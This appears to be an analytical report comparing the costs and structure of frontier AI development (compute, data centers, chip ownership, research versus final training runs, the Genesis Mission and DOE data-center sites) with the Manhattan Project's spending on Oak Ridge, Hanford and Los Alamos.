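| Inference | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
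| **All compute** | **6,800 (70%)** | **180 (57%)** | **192 (62%)** |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | Included under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| **Total expenses** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |

The Chinese figures are firmer because both companies had to publish detailed accounts before selling shares to the public in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on the news site The Information, which had obtained the company's "optimistic" projections for 2025. These showed a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information also reported that training had cost $4.1 billion and that Anthropic's gross margin was 40%. The cost of serving customers was therefore the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI treated all of it as inference.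 Epoch AI could not separate staff from other costs, and it calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

Anthropic's own figures have since come out because it is also preparing to sell shares. A draft of its prospectus put 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters reporting cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Compute was therefore 58% of the total, not 70%. Epoch AI's estimate for compute was only about $0.5 billion too low, but all other expenses came to $5.3 billion instead of $2.9 billion. Share-based pay probably explains part of the gap, since companies often exclude it from the kind of loss that Epoch AI started from. It was certainly a large expense by 2026. In the first half of that year, excluding it and some other non-cash costs turned a small operating loss into an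 adjusted profit of $1.62 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

Compute's share has since fallen slightly further, even though spending on it has grown. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) also reports revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so total operating expenses were about $17 billion, and compute made up 53% of them. Revenue grew faster than compute spending. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending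 is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

OpenAI's costs are less clear, so Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* leaves the company out, though Epoch AI thinks compute was its largest expense too. Leaked audited accounts put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may not have been for compute, but press reports put OpenAI's cloud bill at a similar share of costs, $16 billion or 47%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

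These shares are all well below the 83.5% of the Manhattan Project's money that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford. They also include inference, which companies need to serve customers. A state AGI project that only developed models would need far less of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Without inference, research compute makes up 59% of Anthropic's expenses in Epoch AI's cost table, 51% of MiniMax's and 60% of Z.ai's. Anthropic's true share is probably lower, since the prospectus shows that its other costs were larger than Epoch AI thought.

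### What the builders invest

Four American companies do most of the building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives their capital expenditure in billions of dollars, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the figure for Microsoft's quarter.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Company forecast for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | About 220 |
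| Alphabet, which owns Google | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | About 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| **Total** | **210.2** | **720–740** |

The third-quarter total was 84% higher than a year earlier. In January the four companies' forecasts for 2026 had totaled about $640 billion. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

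The Manhattan Project cost $20 billion in 1996 dollars through August 1945, or a little over $40 billion in today's money. At their third-quarter rate, the four companies spend that much in less than three weeks.

But these are worldwide totals for whole companies, and some of the money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon is also the largest online retailer in the United States, and its cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion. Cloud data centers also run ordinary business software and store files. Not all of the AI money buys compute that developers can use now. Some of it goes to data center leases and power contracts for future capacity, or to maintaining existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

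The four-company total also leaves out other builders of large AI data centers, including Oracle, SpaceX and specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimated in May that total spending on AI chips and data centers would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. The $720–740 billion total is a poor measure of AI investment because it includes some spending that isn't on AI and omits some that is, but it is a good guide to how much a few private companies can spend in a year.

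### Inside one data center

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that servers, the machines that hold the chips, account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center, counting both up-front spending and running costs. The other 40% pays for everything else, including the building, the cooling and electrical equipment, and the electricity.

Other sources divide the cost differently. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% to the data centers themselves. Tully puts GPUs and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost. Some of the difference comes from differing definitions of equipment. Alphabet's split also depends on timing, because a company has to put up a building before it can fill it with chips.

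Electricity is a small part of the total cost. A site drawing a full gigawatt all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $610 million at a plausible industrial price of 7 cents each. That would be two-thirds of the site's yearly running costs on Epoch AI's estimate, but less than 2% of what it cost to build.

Building and equipping the site would make up 89% of its cost over the first five years. At Hanford, the plant accounted for 87% of spending through 1945, when the reactors were still new. The AI plant wears out sooner, at least on paper. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, compared with seven to 40 years for its data centers. An owner who wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep replacing the most expensive part of the plant.

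The fast memory next to the processor accounts for 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Who makes the chips and who owns them

The leading AI developers mostly use chips designed by Nvidia, Google or Amazon, all of which outsource the manufacturing. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, largely in Taiwan. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Construction firms build the data centers, usually for a cloud company or a specialist data center developer.

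Several companies can therefore have a stake in a single chip. Google designs its TPU chips with help from the chip company Broadcom, and TSMC makes them. Anthropic may then lease a TPU for five years through Broadcom, which has sought $60 billion in debt to fund its chips. Parekh puts these leases at about $161 billion in total. Another company may own the building that houses the chip.

Ownership of the buildings can be just as divided. Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

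The big builders own the most chips. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute. Google alone owned about a quarter at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's capital expenditure was $482 million, about a nineteenth of what it spent on compute. This may be changing. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centers that other companies operate.

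A developer that rents capacity still bears the risk that too much is built. The government promised to repay the costs of Groves's contractors, and it could not go bankrupt. A cloud company building for Anthropic has no such customer, so it requires long contracts that are hard to cancel. The draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of spending over a decade with six partners, and Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of it whether or not it used the capacity. The company wrote of its agreement with Google, worth at least $111.1 billion, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

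By November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year, while its revenue in October was running at about $81 billion a year. The payments will be due even if sales stop growing, and if Anthropic can't make them, its suppliers and their lenders will bear the loss. The suppliers have less spare cash to absorb a loss than they used to. Including capital expenditure, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in.

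### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI estimates how much compute the leading developers have for research, training and inference, separately from chip ownership. It counts in H100-equivalents, named after a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a chip with three times the H100's peak speed counts as three. The table gives its estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
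|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's figure is among the better-founded ones because the company has disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Google and Meta are harder to estimate because about half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to select the posts and advertisements people see on services such as Instagram.

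The best estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Companies had bought about 20 million worldwide by then, but not all were installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the share was 51%. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, to models whose weights anyone can download, and to other uses such as recommending videos and generating images.

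A government that took over OpenAI and Anthropic would thus gain their models and any staff who stayed, but hardly any of the chips. It would need the developers' rental contracts or the cloud companies' cooperation to get those. Taking over Google would bring chips as well, since Google has both a leading developer and the largest stock of compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI compute is probably rising. Epoch AI estimated that they had 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and both were adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. If they had 20% and their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's total, they would have about 40% within two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could keep growing at that rate only if the whole industry built faster.

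The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. It grew faster in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more computing power than OpenAI had in total nine months earlier.

Individual sites have also grown. In Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, the largest operating AI data center was xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. The wartime power lines to Oak Ridge could deliver about a third as much. Anthropic has agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of its predecessor, Colossus 1, for up to $15 billion a year, although xAI is a competing model developer.

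## Whether the largest cost marks the hardest part

The largest item in a project's budget is not necessarily the part that matters most or comes closest to failing. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for most of the Manhattan Project's spending, but in 1944 the value of everything Hanford would make came to depend on Los Alamos, which received about 4% of the money. Compute accounts for more than half of a frontier developer's spending, but that doesn't by itself show that compute matters most now.

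### The plutonium crisis at Los Alamos

Los Alamos first planned to use the gun mechanism for both uranium and plutonium. Its early measurements of plutonium came from tiny samples made in cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator. In April 1944 Emilio Segrè's group began testing plutonium from X-10, the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, and found that its nuclei split on their own far more often than those in the cyclotron samples. The cause was a second isotope, plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting. A gun would have brought the pieces of this plutonium together too slowly, and the bomb would have blown itself apart with little effect.

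Hanford's more powerful reactors would make more of the unwanted isotope. Removing it would have required another enrichment plant and a harder separation than uranium's, since the two plutonium isotopes differ in mass by about 0.4%, a third of the difference between the uranium isotopes. In July, about two months before B Reactor started, Oppenheimer and Groves gave up on the plutonium gun.

In August Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, until then a sideline. The physicist Robert Bacher led a new division for the physics of the weapon, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky led another for the explosives. The first test came 11 months later. Los Alamos cost $74 million through the end of 1945, less than the whole Manhattan Project spent in August 1944. If implosion had failed, the $390 million works at Hanford would have been producing material for a bomb that nobody could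 build, and the United States would have had only one bomb in August 1945, the uranium one.

Weapon design also affected how many bombs could be made from the plants' output. Wellerstein recounts that after the first test Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium from the gun bomb into several implosion bombs. Groves refused because he wanted the weapon out as soon as possible and the change would take time. If he had agreed, the new design would have multiplied the number of bombs made from the wartime output of three enrichment plants, which had cost $1 billion.

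### Germany's physicists and its missing industry

Germany had capable physicists but never built an enrichment plant or a production reactor. Otto Hahn had discovered fission there, Werner Heisenberg was one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and the German army started a uranium project in 1939. But early in 1942 the army concluded that atomic weapons would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. Historians usually put Germany's spending at about 8 million Reichsmarks, or some $2 million, a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's cost. In early 1945, more than two years after Fermi's reactor had run in Chicago, Heisenberg's group was still trying to start a small experimental reactor in a cellar at Haigerloch, which never sustained a chain reaction.

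Wellerstein considers Germany's lack of a nuclear industry much more important than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions. That is probably right, since even a perfect theory would not have separated any uranium. But Germany is an imperfect test of what industry contributed, because its science was weaker too. Its physicists wrongly ruled out graphite after impurities distorted a measurement, which left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that saboteurs and bombers attacked. On the night of the Hiroshima bombing, hidden microphones recorded Heisenberg, then in British captivity, greatly overestimating how much uranium a bomb needed. Officials who heard that a bomb was years away had little reason to pay for factories, so Germany's lack of an industry resulted partly from its weaker science.

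The American bomb needed both the plants and the laboratory, and their costs don't show which was harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that production costs $800 million and has a 90% chance of working, while design costs $40 million and has a 50% chance. The chance that both work is 45%. Making production certain to work would raise that only to 50%, but raising design's chance to 60% would bring it to 54%. The next effort should therefore go to design, even though it costs a twentieth as much. The cost of production does show how much a project has to buy, build and staff, and Groves needed DuPont for that work.

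### Research and production on the same chips

An accountant at Oak Ridge could mostly separate research costs from production costs by site, because Clinton Laboratories did experiments and K-25 enriched uranium, each with its own buildings, equipment and staff. An AI developer, by contrast, can use the same chips for an experiment one week and for part of a final training run the next.

Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that the companies never released.

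These are estimates because the Chinese companies disclosed their total research compute but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu divided the number of operations used to train each released model by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplied the result by the hourly rent for a chip. For example, a run of 10^24 operations on chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 per second, working at 25% of that speed, takes roughly 1.1 million chip-hours and costs a little over $2 million at $2 an hour. The actual speed could plausibly range from 15% to 35% of the peak in the first stage of training, and the rent from $1.50 to $3, so the most expensive combination costs almost five times as much as the cheapest.

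MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo. Leaving out Hailuo's final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. All three shares measure spending. Final runs would make up more of the actual computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while staff fix failed jobs or wait between runs.

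Even with these uncertainties, the contrast with Oak Ridge is large. If we apply the shares to the companies' total expenses, final runs made up about 7% of Z.ai's spending and about 10% of MiniMax's. If the final run counts as production and everything before it as research, AI development is mostly research, the reverse of the Manhattan Project. But some of the earlier spending also resembles production. Synthetic data is a raw material for the final run, much as uranium was for Hanford, and a full-scale run that the company abandons began as an attempt at production.

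The experiments also need industrial equipment, because small tests can mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A network design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might save 10% of the compute in a small run but quadruple efficiency in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer who tested it only at the small scale might drop it. A single stage in the laboratory was enough to prove the principle of K-25's barrier, but some AI ideas can only be tested with a large computation.

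Much of the money spent on compute buys what is in effect laboratory equipment, which is useful only to people who know which experiments to run. Compute's large share of the budget therefore doesn't make AI development a manufacturing task.

### How chips differ from fissile material

Chips can be reused after a failed training run. The developer loses time, electricity and rent, but can start another run on the same chips the next day. The chips also keep some value for other users, which is why xAI could lease a whole data center to Anthropic. Y-12's racetracks had no other customer, and after the war the most valuable thing the government could recover from them was the Treasury's silver. An AI project that stopped halfway would still lose money on its chips, which age quickly, but much less of its spending would be tied to one purpose.

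Stealing an AI model would also avoid more of the original cost than stealing a bomb design did. In 1945 Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, and it didn't test a bomb until August 1949. Someone who stole a finished model's weights could run it on rented chips without repeating any of the training. The thief would still need enough chips to run millions of copies, so compute would limit how much work they could get out of the model. Fissile material had to be produced for every bomb, whereas a model is developed once and the cost of running it grows with use.

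Data centers also earn money, whereas Hanford's plutonium had one buyer and no price. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its compute bill. Customers are paying for much of the equipment, and companies would build much of it even if they had no interest in AGI. Total AI investment is therefore a poor estimate of what AGI would cost. A government that took over chips for its own project would also displace paying work, and that cost would not appear in the project's budget.

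There is no agreed test for when AGI is finished. Colonel Nichols could count kilograms of enriched uranium toward the 64 that the Hiroshima bomb contained, and everyone watching the first test knew within seconds that the bomb had worked. The US-China commission's proposal contains two standards for AGI, and nobody knows how much compute would meet either. A state project could count the chips it had installed, but it couldn't tell what fraction of the job they represented.

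### Falling loss and its possible causes

Even for progress short of AGI, it is hard to tell how much comes from better ideas and how much from more compute. Developers seldom publish data that would help separate the two, but in November 2026 OpenAI released a record of its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

The measure is called log-perplexity, or loss. Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model predicts each next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in a text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

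Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoping that developers would adopt the measure for shared safety standards. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, then fitted a trend to the scores of 13 OpenAI models on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose at a rate of about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

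A sudden increase in either new ideas or compute could produce such a break. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that METR should have considered a more mundane explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and then trained several larger models in succession with compute it already had. OpenAI's data center power tripled during 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation depends on both ideas and compute, since it involves a backlog of research and larger models that needed chips.

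OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date, so it can't show whether the improvement came from scale or from better methods or data. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If newer models had lower loss than older ones at the same compute, the difference would have to come from better methods or data. If all the models fell on one curve, the improvement would come from scale.

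The size of the break is uncertain too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of METR's work, puts it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4 and made the later fall look more abrupt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text was small.

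Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. It barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of that progress to later stages of training and to reasoning at length before answering. Kaplan (2026) makes the same objection for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practice tasks such as writing code. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise test scores while loss stays flat.

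Controlled experiments separate the causes better, but only on a small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on various pairings of public training methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the gain came from selecting and cleaning text, which is hard to class as either clever theory or more chips. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. If Davidson is right about scale, the figure for methods may be too low for frontier models.

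Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats ideas and compute as inputs that limit each other. An idea is of little use until someone has the chips to test it, and extra chips are of little use to a company that has run out of good ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

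(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. Doubling labor alone would raise the pace by 46%, doubling compute alone by 37%, and doubling both would double it. METR had attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. That share falls below half once Tadepalli accounts for the company's incentive to expand its compute as AI makes its researchers more productive.

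This kind of formula also provides the best argument for judging an input's importance by its share of the budget. A company that spent its research money as efficiently as possible would put 45% into compute, matching compute's exponent, which measures how much the pace of progress rises when compute grows by a small percentage. Real companies may not spend that efficiently, and the exponents are assumptions. Even if the exponents are right, they describe only the value of slightly more of each input. The formula gives zero progress if either compute or labor is missing.

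### Developers with a tenth of the compute

The best Chinese models, and the best models whose weights anyone can download, have not fallen very far behind the leading models, which suggests that compute does not decide everything. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the lag of downloadable models as roughly constant. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, is an earlier example. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1, the model R1 followed.

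A developer with less compute might make up for it by finding better methods than the leaders, copying their methods, or training on their models' answers. Only the first could put it ahead, and Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies have an advantage there. Scarcity may push them to be efficient, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. On Greenblatt's formula, a company with equally productive researchers and a tenth of the research compute would make software progress only about 35% as fast, so it would need to get ideas from elsewhere to stay close.

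Followers can sometimes catch up quickly by copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. In such cases the leader has already shown that such a system can be built, which saves followers from exploring approaches that lead nowhere.

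Training on a stronger model's answers, often called distillation, probably saves the most. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's existing Qwen models on R1's answers. The table compares the results on MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
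| Qwen trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Same method | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Same method | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Same method | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but lost much of its ability in science, so a single benchmark can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Followers still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Epoch AI concludes that they probably can't close the whole gap, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would let them.

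The success of followers is weak evidence that compute matters little, because followers learn from experiments that leaders paid for. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. A company that copies well should be able to skip many experiments and devote more of its research compute to final training runs. MiniMax used 22.6% of its research compute for final runs, which fits this pattern. But Z.ai used only 12.3%, which is close to OpenAI's share, and MiniMax's share would also be close to OpenAI's without its video models. Both companies still used most of their research compute for other work, so copying had not spared them from having to find out what worked on their own systems.

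Leaders can also make copying harder by keeping their best models to themselves or selling access only to chosen customers. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for its own training run, while the leader kept advancing. A state project could use these shortcuts if it were content to stay slightly behind, but one that aimed to reach AGI first would have nobody to copy and would have to pay for the failed experiments as well as the successful ones.

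## What the US government adds to AI construction, and what it could add

Private companies pay for nearly all the experiments and training runs behind American frontier AI. The federal government's own AI program is far smaller and applies AI to scientific research. The government also offers companies land for data centers, and for a time the offer included land where K-25 once stood.

### The Genesis Mission

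President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It put the energy secretary in charge of a platform combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, federal scientific data and AI models trained for particular sciences. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform to work on, and 270 days to try to demonstrate it on one of them. But the order provided no money. It made the demonstration "subject to available appropriations", meaning whatever Congress had granted. Roosevelt, by contrast, approved $500 million for the bomb in December 1942.

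In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD. The signers had either told the department they were interested or already had related projects with it. Such memorandums usually don't require anyone to deliver anything. DuPont's letter contract of December 1942 was also short and preliminary, but it let the company start work on a plutonium plant.

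Federal spending on the mission has been modest. By mid-2026 the department had awarded $320 million to build the platform and was offering $294 million to teams working on the scientific problems, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Most of this came out of the department's ordinary budget. The two sums total $614 million, which Anthropic spends on compute in about six days. All federal agencies together had committed about $5 billion by July, roughly half of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter. The administration also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office to support the mission and build AI supercomputers, but the House signaled that it would leave the money out.

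The Genesis Mission's aims are also scattered. IFP points out that it has 26 goals, including fusion power, cheaper housing and the digitizing of old nuclear records, while the Manhattan Project had one. Groves could turn down anything that did not help produce a bomb, but the Genesis Mission's director has no such test for choosing between a fusion model and a better way to clean up nuclear waste.

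On July 22, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced the first projects chosen from the applications, along with more than $800 million in commitments from the mission's partners. The partners, which by then included 41 companies, nonprofits and foundations, promised computing time, cloud credits, access to models, expertise and some cash. The total may be overstated, because a company can value its own credits at prices that a large customer would never pay. Even so, the Genesis partners are contributing their own resources in return for access to the department's data, expertise and facilities, whereas Groves reimbursed his contractors' costs. Japan has also joined, in what the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* calls the mission's first international partnership.

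Energy Secretary Wright told an audience in May 2026 that "the government is not going to design the new biggest machines" and would not build them either. GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) quotes him and describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory got Lux, a supercomputer it developed with AMD. The laboratory leases and operates the machine and supplies the data, space, power and cooling. This reverses the arrangement at K-25, where the government owned the equipment and a company ran it.

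### Land for private data centers

In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites that could hold AI data centers. It then chose four of them, Oak Ridge, Paducah, Savannah River and Idaho National Laboratory, and invited companies to propose projects there. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called this a step to "accelerate the next Manhattan Project". The department made a separate deal for a fifth site, at Portsmouth in southern Ohio.

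| Site | Former or main use | Data center plan | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Wartime uranium enrichment | Two parcels, 245 acres in all | Department turned down proposals for now, August 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Cold War plutonium and tritium | 1 gigawatt | Department chose Amentum to negotiate a lease, July 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Uranium enrichment until 2013 | 1.8 gigawatts | Department chose Brookfield as developer, July 2026; completion due in 2031 |
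| Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor research | About 44,000 acres on offer | First proposals due November 2025 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Cold War uranium enrichment | 10 gigawatts | First 800 megawatts due in 2028 |

DuPont reluctantly returned to nuclear work in 1950 at Savannah River. On July 20, 2026, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease for a data center at the site. The data center would have about two gigawatts of its own generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. The selection is not a final award (NNSA 2026), and the lease still depends on negotiations, permits and safety reviews.

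The Oak Ridge plan has stalled. One of the two parcels there included 83 acres of the Manhattan Project National Historical Park, on the former site of K-25. Companies submitted proposals before the December 2025 deadline, but *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds, late August 2026) reported that the department was turning them down for now while it completed leases in Ohio and Kentucky. A spokesman said the department hadn't ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge, and the only reason he gave for the change was that its resources were going elsewhere.

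Nuclear companies are taking up much of the land instead, so for now Oak Ridge is closer to resuming its wartime work of enriching uranium than to joining the AI build-out. The Department of Energy has transferred more than 2,500 acres at Oak Ridge to the community, according to its *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026), and the French-owned company Orano plans a uranium enrichment plant there. In December, Tennessee and two other states began drafting agreements to host a federal nuclear campus, according to Patel's *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (2026).

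Portsmouth is by far the largest project. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centers, and OpenAI has agreed to lease about eight of the ten gigawatts for 20 years. The first buildings may not be on federal land, however. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, found that SB Energy's permit applications covered a little over 1,000 acres of private land near the old enrichment plant, which is still being cleaned up. SB Energy had secured options to buy that land from its owners, whereas in 1943 the government announced that it would take the land at Hanford.

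### A landlord instead of an owner

The government owned everything at Hanford and Oak Ridge and bore the losses, but it generally owns only the land at the new data center sites. Under the terms for the first three sites the government offered, described in Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), the developer has to build and operate the data center, arrange its own grid connection and take everything down at the end. At Paducah, private investors are to put up more than $100 billion. Brookfield will run the data center, and the energy company NextEra will own the power plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

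The arrangement costs the government little and may save it money. The Department of Energy (2026) says that SB Energy will pay to speed up the cleanup at Portsmouth. *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that the government expects cleanup at Paducah to cost about $17 billion and last until 2065. But a landlord has little say in what its tenants produce. Groves could change K-25's enrichment target during construction because he controlled the plant. If the government wanted OpenAI to use the Ohio campus for a national project, it would have to bargain for the capacity or find a legal power to take it. The Department of Energy's announcement of the Ohio deal, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), says only that the campus "could have dedicated support" for research in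 areas such as fusion and national security.

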